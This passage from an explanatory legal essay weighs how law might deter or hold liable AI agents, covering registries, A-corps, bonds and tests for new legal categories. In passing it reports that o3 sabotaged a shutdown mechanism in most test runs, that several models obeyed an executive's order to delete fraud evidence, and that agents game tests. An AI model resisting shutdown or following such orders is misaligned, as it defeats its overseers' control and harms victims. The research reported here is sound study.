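Arbel and colleagues argue that the law could influence the agent directly, as well as the people who control it. Like AI Frontiers, they start from an agent's need for money and computing power, which a court could take away. They add that agents already change course when one route to a goal becomes slow or costly. If an agent would lose resources for causing harm, a capable agent with this information should choose another route, even if it feels no fear.

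They think liability for owners isn't enough, and they compare AI agents to employees. If a Walmart employee goes on a killing spree, the company usually had no way to foresee it and couldn't have watched every worker all the time. The employee could have prevented the murders by not committing them. Similarly, an AI agent's owner may have taken every reasonable precaution and still not know what the agent will do next.

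Suing an AI agent can deter it only if the agent knows about the penalty and the penalty sets back its goal by more than the harmful act advances it. An agent with $50,000 can't lose more than that, so agents, like firms, can be judgment-proof.

To be deterred, the agent must also have some further use for the money. The purchasing agent spends the firm's money on the firm's orders. If its task ends on Friday, it has no use for the money that a judgment takes two years later. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that an owner might take a company's assets as dividends and close the company. They suggest that owners might pay successful agents a kind of salary by letting them use some of the assets for their own goals. That would give the agent something to lose, but few firms would want a purchasing agent that pursues its own goals.

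Some critics think better software would make legal penalties unnecessary. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that modern software design can control AI agents in ways that are arguably stronger than the law's control over human agents. For example, a hosting service's server could refuse any deletion request from an account without permission to delete. If someone sets the permissions correctly, this protects the files even when the threat of a lawsuit has no effect on the agent's behavior.

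*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises a different objection, that an agent told to make as much money as legally possible might find loopholes too complicated for humans to notice. No court can punish conduct that nobody detects. The paper considers whether agents could instead treat the law as binding on them, but calls this an open question, partly because agents often find ways to score well on a test without doing what it is meant to measure.

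### What do experiments show?

Research on how AI agents respond to penalties is recent and mostly uses simulations. *Law in Silico* (2025) used the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to simulate crime in several countries. Simulated rates of theft, assault and prostitution fell when the legal consequences were made to seem more severe. This is only weak evidence that penalties would deter AI agents, because the model was simulating people. It could have learned from human writing that thieves fear prison without avoiding penalties itself when it works as an agent.

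*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found no such effect among AI agents in a game where players choose how many tokens to contribute and can punish one another. The option to punish raised humans' contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens but lowered AI agents' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on the model. The researchers also tried calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" and concluded that its cost, not its name, explained the fall. However, the agents tended to punish the wrong players, including those who contributed most conspicuously, so a court that punished the right party might have more effect.

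Penalties also failed to deter crime in a simulated society of AI agents described in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026). After a sanction, the median time until the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. But one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Its instructions were to create conflict, and it treated being reported as more conflict rather than as a setback. So the experiment mostly shows that a penalty won't deter an agent whose goal it serves.

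*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tests agents on a purchasing task, which is closer to what a firm's agent would face than a simulated theft. The agent reads either nothing about fines or one of three warnings: that a $2,400 fine is "unlikely but possible", that a $4,800 fine is "possible", or that a $7,200 fine is "likely". Because the fine and its likelihood rise together, comparing these conditions can't show which of the two matters. Other versions of the experiment add social signals, pressure from an employee or an instruction to comply.

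Developers' choices may matter more than any penalty. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested each model ten times in a scenario where a chief executive tells an AI agent to delete evidence of fraud and violence. Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 obeyed every time, DeepSeek v3.2 nine times and Grok-4 five times. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 always refused. These are older models, and the experiment didn't test penalties, but it shows how much models from different developers can differ when given the same illegal order.

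None of these experiments tested the penalty Arbel and colleagues have in mind, which is taking money or computing power from an agent that needs it for a long-term goal. They built an online simulation where readers can test how models respond to changing legal incentives, but a controlled trial would be better evidence. An AI Frontiers commentary sympathetic to a limited legal status also says that much more work is needed to find out whether legal incentives would influence AI systems.

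Even if agents respond to penalties, victims may not need to sue them. A firm that is liable for deleted files can tell its agent that deleting a stranger's files would cost $3 million. The firm can also withdraw the agent's permission to delete anything. Suing the agent itself would help most where its owner can't control it or it has no owner.

### Which agent is the defendant?

A penalty deters an agent only if it falls on something the agent's goals depend on. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, Betty has no reason to stop. If they care only that at least one of them succeeds, Anna may confess to protect Betty, and a court has to punish both.

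AI agents make this much harder. Suppose the purchasing agent starts 17 copies of itself, and one of them passes some work to a small model made by another company. The small model deletes the files and stops running a minute later. A victim who wanted to sue "the agent" could mean the original agent, the copy that passed on the work, or the small model.

| Possible defendant | Difficulty |
|---|---|
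| The small model's running copy | It no longer exists and owned nothing |
| The whole group of copies | They had different tasks and may have had different goals |
| The underlying model | Many other firms use the same model for unrelated work |
| The purchasing agent after an update | It may behave differently from the version that caused the harm |

A product name does little to identify which agent to sue. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes an open-source agent that became popular in January 2026 as Clawdbot and within a week was renamed Moltbot, then OpenClaw. It ran on each user's own machine, so many separate agents shared the same name.

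It is also unclear what an agent would treat as a loss. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that had already resisted shutdown resisted more when the prompt warned that the computer held the only copy of the model. This suggests that some models may resist shutdown less if other copies survive. If so, a court might not deter anything by shutting down one copy of the purchasing agent.

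Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run, so that courts don't have to count copies of an agent. The company would receive a digital key, and its managing agent could give other agents limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. Anything an agent did with the company's credentials would count as the company's act, so the company couldn't escape liability by arguing that one copy had exceeded its authority.

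They also predict that the managing agent would share control only with agents that had the same goals, because others might waste the company's assets or expose it to lawsuits. Companies whose agents had conflicting goals would fail, and each surviving company would come to behave like a single agent that the law could deter. This is plausible for agents that plan well and manage the same assets for years, but no one has shown that it happens.

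The legal part of the proposal is more convincing than the psychological part. A company with a registered owner is a much clearer defendant than a group of temporary copies. But the A-corp would normally have limited liability, so its owner could fund it with very little money. Arbel and colleagues would rely on veil piercing and the owners' direct liability, and would be willing to reduce the A-corp's limited liability protection if it proved too generous.

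### Identifiers that point to a person

Finding a responsible human or company is easier than deciding which software counts as one agent. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe an identification system that came out of an August workshop with 25 participants. The owner would register the agent with an independent registry, and the agent would receive a code that didn't reveal the owner's name. Someone harmed by the agent could ask the registry to trace the code, and the registry could release private details through legal process.

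Each agent could also have a profile listing the models it uses, its safety test results, the person or company it acts for and what it is allowed to do. In the purchasing-agent case, the seller could check the agent's spending limit before shipping $400,000 of goods, but ignore the profile for a small order. The system would have to record when agents split, merge or copy themselves, and work both for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds and for those that exist for 20 years.

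Hadfield and colleagues say this needs no new legislation, because the industry could build it from existing and proposed technical standards. They doubt that accountability requires legal personhood, and they also worry about liability shields.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would require some of the same records. It covers consumer-facing agents, which would need documented, limited permission that the user could withdraw, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. Agents would also have to keep records of their actions. The purchasing agent works for a business, so the bill might not cover it.

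### Werbach's registration scheme

Kevin Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, combines identification with some of the benefits of a company. His scheme has three levels of registration:

| Level | What the agent's owner does or receives |
|---|---|
| Basic | A unique identifier for the agent |
| Standard | A new kind of legal object with defined attributes, and legal protections that encourage owners to register |
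| Full | A surety bond and an agreed method for resolving disputes |

A surety bond is a third party's promise to pay if the registrant doesn't. The bond would operate through a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically, and both people and software could read the dispute rules. Werbach would keep the register on a blockchain. Arbel and colleagues think a blockchain would be a drawback for A-corps, because blockchain systems are usually meant to avoid government involvement and keep users anonymous.

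Werbach's scheme offers limited liability as one incentive to register, with courts able to pierce the veil and hold owners liable as a backstop. Stronger protection will lead more owners to register but leave them with less to lose. The bond is required only at the highest level, so if owners could get limited liability at the standard level, a firm could register its purchasing agent, put $50,000 behind it and have almost no financial reason to pay for the approval step.

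Veil piercing would be a weak substitute for a bond, because courts use it unpredictably and only after the harm has occurred. The size of the bond would matter far more to victims than whether the agent is a new legal object, as would the size of the assigned assets and insurance in Mocanu's proposal.

Werbach expects registration to give insurers the information they need and to create an insurance market that doesn't depend on government mandates. Better information would help insurers check precautions, which is valuable in Shavell's model. But it wouldn't give a poor owner a reason to insure against losses that fall on others. Trading partners might insist on insurance before dealing with an agent, but the families who lost photographs had no chance to insist on it.

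### Does registration help without a new legal status?

Registration can help a victim find the responsible firm. It can also show who gave the agent permission to act, which may help prove carelessness, and let the firm or a registry cancel that permission. Registration can do all this even if the agent remains ordinary property. A new legal status would add little unless it also provided money to compensate victims or made someone liable who wasn't before.

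Even if AI agents have a legal status, victims may not be able to identify a defendant without such records. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib call the naming rule in Argentina's bill "A label, not a leash" because a victim must still find out which company's agents caused the harm.

A voluntary register would miss many of the most harmful agents. An agent breaking into a computer system has no reason to show its identifier, and an owner planning a fraud has no reason to register. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require registration for agents that act in public and require businesses to check agents' credentials before dealing with them. Broughel's *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents* describes a similar proposal that would make computing providers and payment companies liable for dealing with an unregistered agent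 without financial backing.

This could work even against an agent without an owner, because the agent would still have to buy computing power and move money. But it would burden ordinary users if providers refused legitimate agents to avoid liability. Hadfield and colleagues warn that strict limits on payments could push agents towards less regulated systems, including cryptocurrencies. A legislature could start with agents that open bank accounts or rent large amounts of computing power, where businesses can check credentials before harm occurs.

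## When is a new legal category justified?

Registers, compulsory insurance and stricter liability don't require a new legal category, so supporters of one have to show what else it would add. Lawyers had a similar argument about the internet in the 1990s. A decade earlier, the congressman behind the American semiconductor chip act proposed a test for deciding when a new technology needs a special right.

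### The law of the horse

At a 1996 conference on the law of cyberspace, the federal judge Frank Easterbrook told the audience that their subject made no more sense than a "law of the horse". In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook, 1996), he points out that courts have decided many cases about people buying horses, racing them and getting kicked by them, but that someone who read every case about kicks would still not understand tort law. He argues that even a future horse trader would learn more from general courses on property, torts and commercial transactions.

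Easterbrook also doubted that lawyers knew enough to write special rules. Their predictions about technology are usually wrong, so a law designed around today's computers will soon be out of date. They had not even settled the law on photocopiers, since American courts still disagreed about when a company's researchers could copy journal articles. He advised legislators to do little beyond making rights clear enough for people to bargain over them. Their first choice of who holds a right should be easy to reverse, because legislators make mistakes and interest groups influence them.

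This advice suits contracts better than accidents. The seller and the firm in the purchasing-agent case could have agreed in advance who would bear the cost of an unwanted order. The families who lost photographs had never heard of the firm, so they couldn't have bargained with it.

Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies a similar argument to AI. Dickinson thinks special rules for new technology are "bespoke but brittle" and protect established companies, while the general tools of the common law (the rules that judges develop case by case) are already available. But those tools leave gaps. For example, courts often refuse to award damages for negligence that causes only financial loss, whether or not the technology is new.

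Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, replied that a specialised field can teach lawyers something general. Law is only one of four things that limit what people do. The others are social norms, prices and what Lessig calls architecture, meaning the physical world or, online, the code. A ban on selling pornography to children works much better in shops than online, because a shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child and a website operator can't. The legislature could change the ban, or encourage browsers that signal to websites that a user is a child without revealing the child's name.

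An AI agent's permissions are architecture in this sense, and changing them may prevent more harm than changing the agent's legal status. Lessig's reply is therefore a good reason to study the technology, but it doesn't show that the technology needs its own legal category. One of his own suggestions for dealing with spam was trespass law, which is centuries old.

Lessig also warned that people may not notice when a government regulates through code. If a law required payment companies to block unregistered agents, a user whose payment failed might blame the software and never complain to a legislator.

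### Are robots and AI agents different enough?

The law professor Ryan Calo argued in 2015 that robotics would challenge the law in ways the internet had not, because robots can cause physical harm, they do things nobody anticipated, and people react to them as if they were alive. In a passage quoted by The Fiscal Times, he says robots "increasingly blur the line between person and instrument".

In Calo's view, a technology deserves special legal treatment if its widespread use would require systemic changes to the law, either to preserve an existing balance of values or to replace it. The legal philosopher John Danaher, writing for the think tank IEET, calls this position "moderate legal exceptionalism". It lies between demanding special law for every invention and insisting that general law can always be adapted.

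The purchasing agent has no body, but it can act in unexpected ways, and it may upset an existing balance. Victims can normally sue an employer for what a human buyer does wrong on the job, but they may lose that claim when a firm replaces the buyer with software. Phillip Morgan's principle of "tech-impartiality", described by Lim and Morgan in *The Cambridge Handbook of Private Law and Artificial Intelligence*, holds that tort law should neither favour nor discourage a new technology that creates the same level of risk as the old one. Morgan would restore the balance with a statute making businesses liable for their AI systems much as they are for employees. This would change the law substantially without making the AI a legal person.

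Jack Balkin, another law professor, argues in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015) against Calo's method of building law on a technology's "essential characteristics", because a technology's effects depend on how people use it. People may also treat the same robot as a person for some purposes and as an object for others. If Balkin is right, a law on AI agents should apply to particular uses, such as spending a firm's money or handling strangers' data, rather than to every system above some level of autonomy. A court can also check what an agent had access to more easily than how autonomous it was.

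### What kind of problem is it?

New technology causes several kinds of legal problem, and few of them require a new category. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) distinguishes four. A new activity may need rules of its own, as cars needed traffic rules. Courts may be uncertain how an existing rule applies, as they were about whether software was a good or a service. A rule may cover too much or too little. For example, American disability law protected people with an existing impairment but apparently not people whose genes put them at risk of one. Finally, a rule may be obsolete because it rests on an assumption that is no longer true.

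AI agents raise all four. Victims may need a new rule on logs to find out whose agent harmed them. It is uncertain whether American courts will treat an agent as a product. The EU's product liability rules cover damage to a family's files but not to a shop's. The limit on an employer's liability for an employee's personal errands assumes that the victim can sue the employee instead, but a victim can't sue software. A legislature could deal with each of these by amending the rule concerned.

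Not every new object causes a legal problem. Bennett Moses repeats a story that Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court judge, told about a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a case about a butter churn because there was no law of churns.

Courts can sometimes resolve disputes over something that fits no existing category. In *Davis v. Davis*, a divorced couple disagreed about what to do with their frozen embryos. The trial judge treated the embryos as children and gave custody to the woman. An appeals court then gave the couple joint control. The Tennessee Supreme Court held that embryos were neither persons nor property, and decided the case by weighing the two adults' interests. A court could similarly decide who pays for an agent's mistake without deciding what the agent is. But one ruling may not settle the law, and disputes over embryos continued after *Davis*.

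Bennett Moses also explains why better drafting can't prevent all these problems. A legislator who bans "vehicles" from a park can say whether the ban includes bicycles, but can't foresee every future machine. The word "mother" was clear until in vitro fertilisation allowed one woman to provide the egg and another to give birth. A statutory definition of an AI agent could fail in the same way when developers build something its drafters didn't imagine. Bennett Moses therefore has more confidence in courts, agencies and law reform bodies that can keep adjusting the rules.

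### The Kastenmeier-Remington test

A 1979 bill in Congress would have extended copyright to chip layouts in only 14 lines, by treating the patterns on a chip as pictures. It proved more controversial than expected and failed.

The House Judiciary Committee's *Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984* (1984), a report on the later bill, explains why the committee preferred a separate right. Copyright had excluded useful objects for nearly 200 years, and the committee, which wrote that "a mask work is not a book," feared that an exception for chips would distort that rule. On this view, a special law can protect general law from distortion. Easterbrook objected to separating a subject from the rest of the law, but the committee wanted that separation so that courts would not apply rules made for chips to lamps and car wheels.

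Robert Kastenmeier, who chaired the subcommittee responsible, later wrote an article with Michael Remington on when Congress should create such rights. Kastenmeier and Remington (1986), in *The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984*, put the burden of proof on the supporters of a new right. Trosow (2005), in *Sui Generis Database Legislation*, sets out the four things that supporters must show:

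- The new right fits the existing legal framework without violating its basic principles.
- It has a reasonably clear and satisfactory definition.
- They have presented an honest analysis of all its costs and benefits.
- It will enrich the public domain (the material that everyone may use freely), and the benefit to the public outweighs the gain to owners.

Trosow applied this test to a series of American bills that would have given databases special protection. He concluded that the bills, the last of which died in 2004, failed every part. Protecting collections of facts conflicted with copyright's requirement of originality, and users could not have known how much of a database they were allowed to take. The most substantial economic evidence came from a report that two large publishers had commissioned, and the law professor Pamela Samuelson found almost no data in it to support the proposed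 right. Trosow opposed the bills, but the EU's evaluations of its own database right later found no proven benefit, which gave his conclusion some support.

The chip act shows a weakness in the test, which covers whether a right is justified when Congress creates it but not how long the problem is likely to last. The committee had a specific problem to solve, since copying a chip cost less than $50,000 while developing one could cost up to $100 million. Yet hardly anyone registers a chip layout today. Legislators could fix this weakness by also asking supporters what would make the new category unnecessary.

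### How should the test change for liability?

A liability category fits existing law if it leaves victims' current claims in place, or if there is a good reason to remove them. It should also treat similar victims alike. Under Britain's 2018 act, victims of self-driving cars don't have to prove fault, but victims of human drivers still do. In Lim and Morgan's handbook, James Goudkamp argues that the act's designers don't seem to have noticed that they were favouring victims of self-driving cars, and that they gave too little thought to alternatives. The more generous treatment may be justified, but legislators should choose it deliberately.

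The definition of an AI agent in a liability category must meet a higher standard than the definition in a property right. Congress defined chips broadly so that the chip act would cover new manufacturing methods, but Goldberg's *Semiconductor Chip Protection as a Case Study* still lists the act's definition of the technology as one of three areas with shortcomings. A designer whose product falls outside the act loses a right but can still rely on contracts. If an AI agent falls outside a liability category, a stranger may lose compensation, and the agent's owner may have arranged it that way. The definition must therefore be hard to evade, and victims must be able to show, without access to the agent's code, that it applies.

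Kidwell (1986) adds in *Software and Semiconductors* that even a clear rule can fail if courts lack the information or skill to apply it. For instance, a judge may be unable to tell whether an employee who approved an agent's actions had reviewed them.

An assessment of a new legal category should count its effects on people who never chose to deal with the agent, as well as premiums, legal fees and the useful work that firms would give up. It should compare the category with amending existing law, because almost any new category looks good next to doing nothing. Kidwell warns that legislators often don't know how a rule will affect behaviour. In 1984 nobody could be sure that protecting chips would encourage research. It is also not yet known how often purchasing agents delete strangers' files.

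The requirement to enrich the public domain needs replacing altogether, because an expired liability rule leaves nothing comparable to a chip layout that everyone can use freely once protection ends. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a suitable standard in 1970 when he argued that accident law should reduce the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them.

Without the approval step, the purchasing agent causes an expected $60,000 of harm a year. A firm with $500,000 in assets expects to pay $10,000 of that. If a new legal status lets the firm put the agent in a separate entity with $50,000 in assets, it expects to pay only $1,000. The firm gains $9,000 a year and its victims lose the same amount, while the expected harm stays at $60,000. The status would benefit the public only if it led firms to use agents they would otherwise avoid out of caution, and those agents' value exceeded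 the harm they caused.

### Do lessons from property rights carry over?

Chip designers can choose whether to register for a property right in their designs, so low registration suggests that they don't value it. Usage can't show whether people value a liability rule such as the Price-Anderson Act, because the rule is compulsory. But many proposals for AI agents, including Delaware's draft, are voluntary, so the record of unused rights is relevant to them.

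The main danger of a legal status for AI agents may also be that many owners adopt it to limit their liability, leaving other people to bear the losses. Unused property rights, by contrast, do little damage. The chip act and the European Cooperative Society had too few users, so they offer little evidence about this danger.

A shortage of court cases is hard to interpret under either kind of law. Kasch found only one published decision in the chip act's first eight years, which could mean that the act deterred copying or that it was irrelevant. Liability rules are somewhat easier to assess because many accidents leave a record even when nobody sues. If deletions and lawsuits both become rare, it is plausible that the rules are deterring deletions. If deletions stay common but lawsuits are rare, victims probably find it too hard to sue.

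The choice of examples can bias the comparison too. Critics of special law tend to cite rights that few people use. Successful categories eventually stop looking special, so few business owners think of the limited liability company as an experiment. Nobody has a complete list of special legal categories, so the failure rate is unknown.

Some of the lessons carry over to AI agents. An unstable definition causes trouble whether the law is protecting an asset or assigning a debt, especially when the technology changes fast. In both cases, it also makes sense to check whether contracts and existing law are already enough. For databases they mostly were, but contracts can't protect people who aren't party to them, such as the owners of the deleted files.

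Limited liability for AI companies would probably be even harder to repeal than the database right. European publishers defended that right even after two evaluations had found no proven benefit. Owners of AI companies with limited liability would have at least as much reason to defend it, and the people who would gain from repeal are future accident victims, who don't yet know they will be victims. If a category instead made owners pay more, the industry would immediately start lobbying against it.

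### Pilots, expiry dates, reviews and data

Easterbrook's advice to make choices easy to reverse suggests several safeguards, though each has had mixed results.

A pilot scheme tests a rule on a few participants. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a sandbox in 2016 where firms could test new financial products under supervision. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found in 2020 that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering than comparable firms that had not entered. The comparison makes this useful evidence, but raising capital is a benefit to the firms. A pilot for AI agents would also need to measure how much compensation victims received and how quickly.

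An expiry date forces legislators to decide again whether to keep a law. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 originally covered only reactors licensed within ten years, so Congress had to keep renewing it. At the 1975 renewal, Congress began replacing the government's money with contributions from reactor owners. But legislators can easily remove an expiry date or set it far in the future. Congress made the boat-hull right permanent before anyone had evaluated it, and the latest Price-Anderson renewal lasts 40 years.

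Ending a liability category needs more care than ending a property right, because people may discover their losses after the law has expired. The Price-Anderson Act therefore let reactors keep their cover if they were licensed before the expiry date. A pilot scheme for companies run by AI agents could similarly require each company to keep its insurance or deposit for several years after closing.

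A mandatory review can lead to reform, but often slowly. The EU's 1985 product liability directive required a report every five years. The fifth report, in 2018, found that it had become unclear how basic terms such as "product" applied to digital technology, and this led to the revised directive of 2024. The duty to review the database right achieved much less, partly because the Commission faced no consequences for missing a deadline. A legislature could make a law expire unless the review appears on time.

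Reviewers also need data from the law's early years, which they usually can't reconstruct later. Since 2021, the American road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. In 2024 the robotaxi company Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million for leaving out important details of a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. The reports help investigators find dangerous faults, but they don't include the total distance driven, so they aren't enough on their own to compare companies' crash rates. Records on AI agents would similarly need to include how many tasks the agents carry out as well as how many go wrong. Collecting the same figures for ordinary companies that use similar agents would help show whether the new legal category had made any difference.
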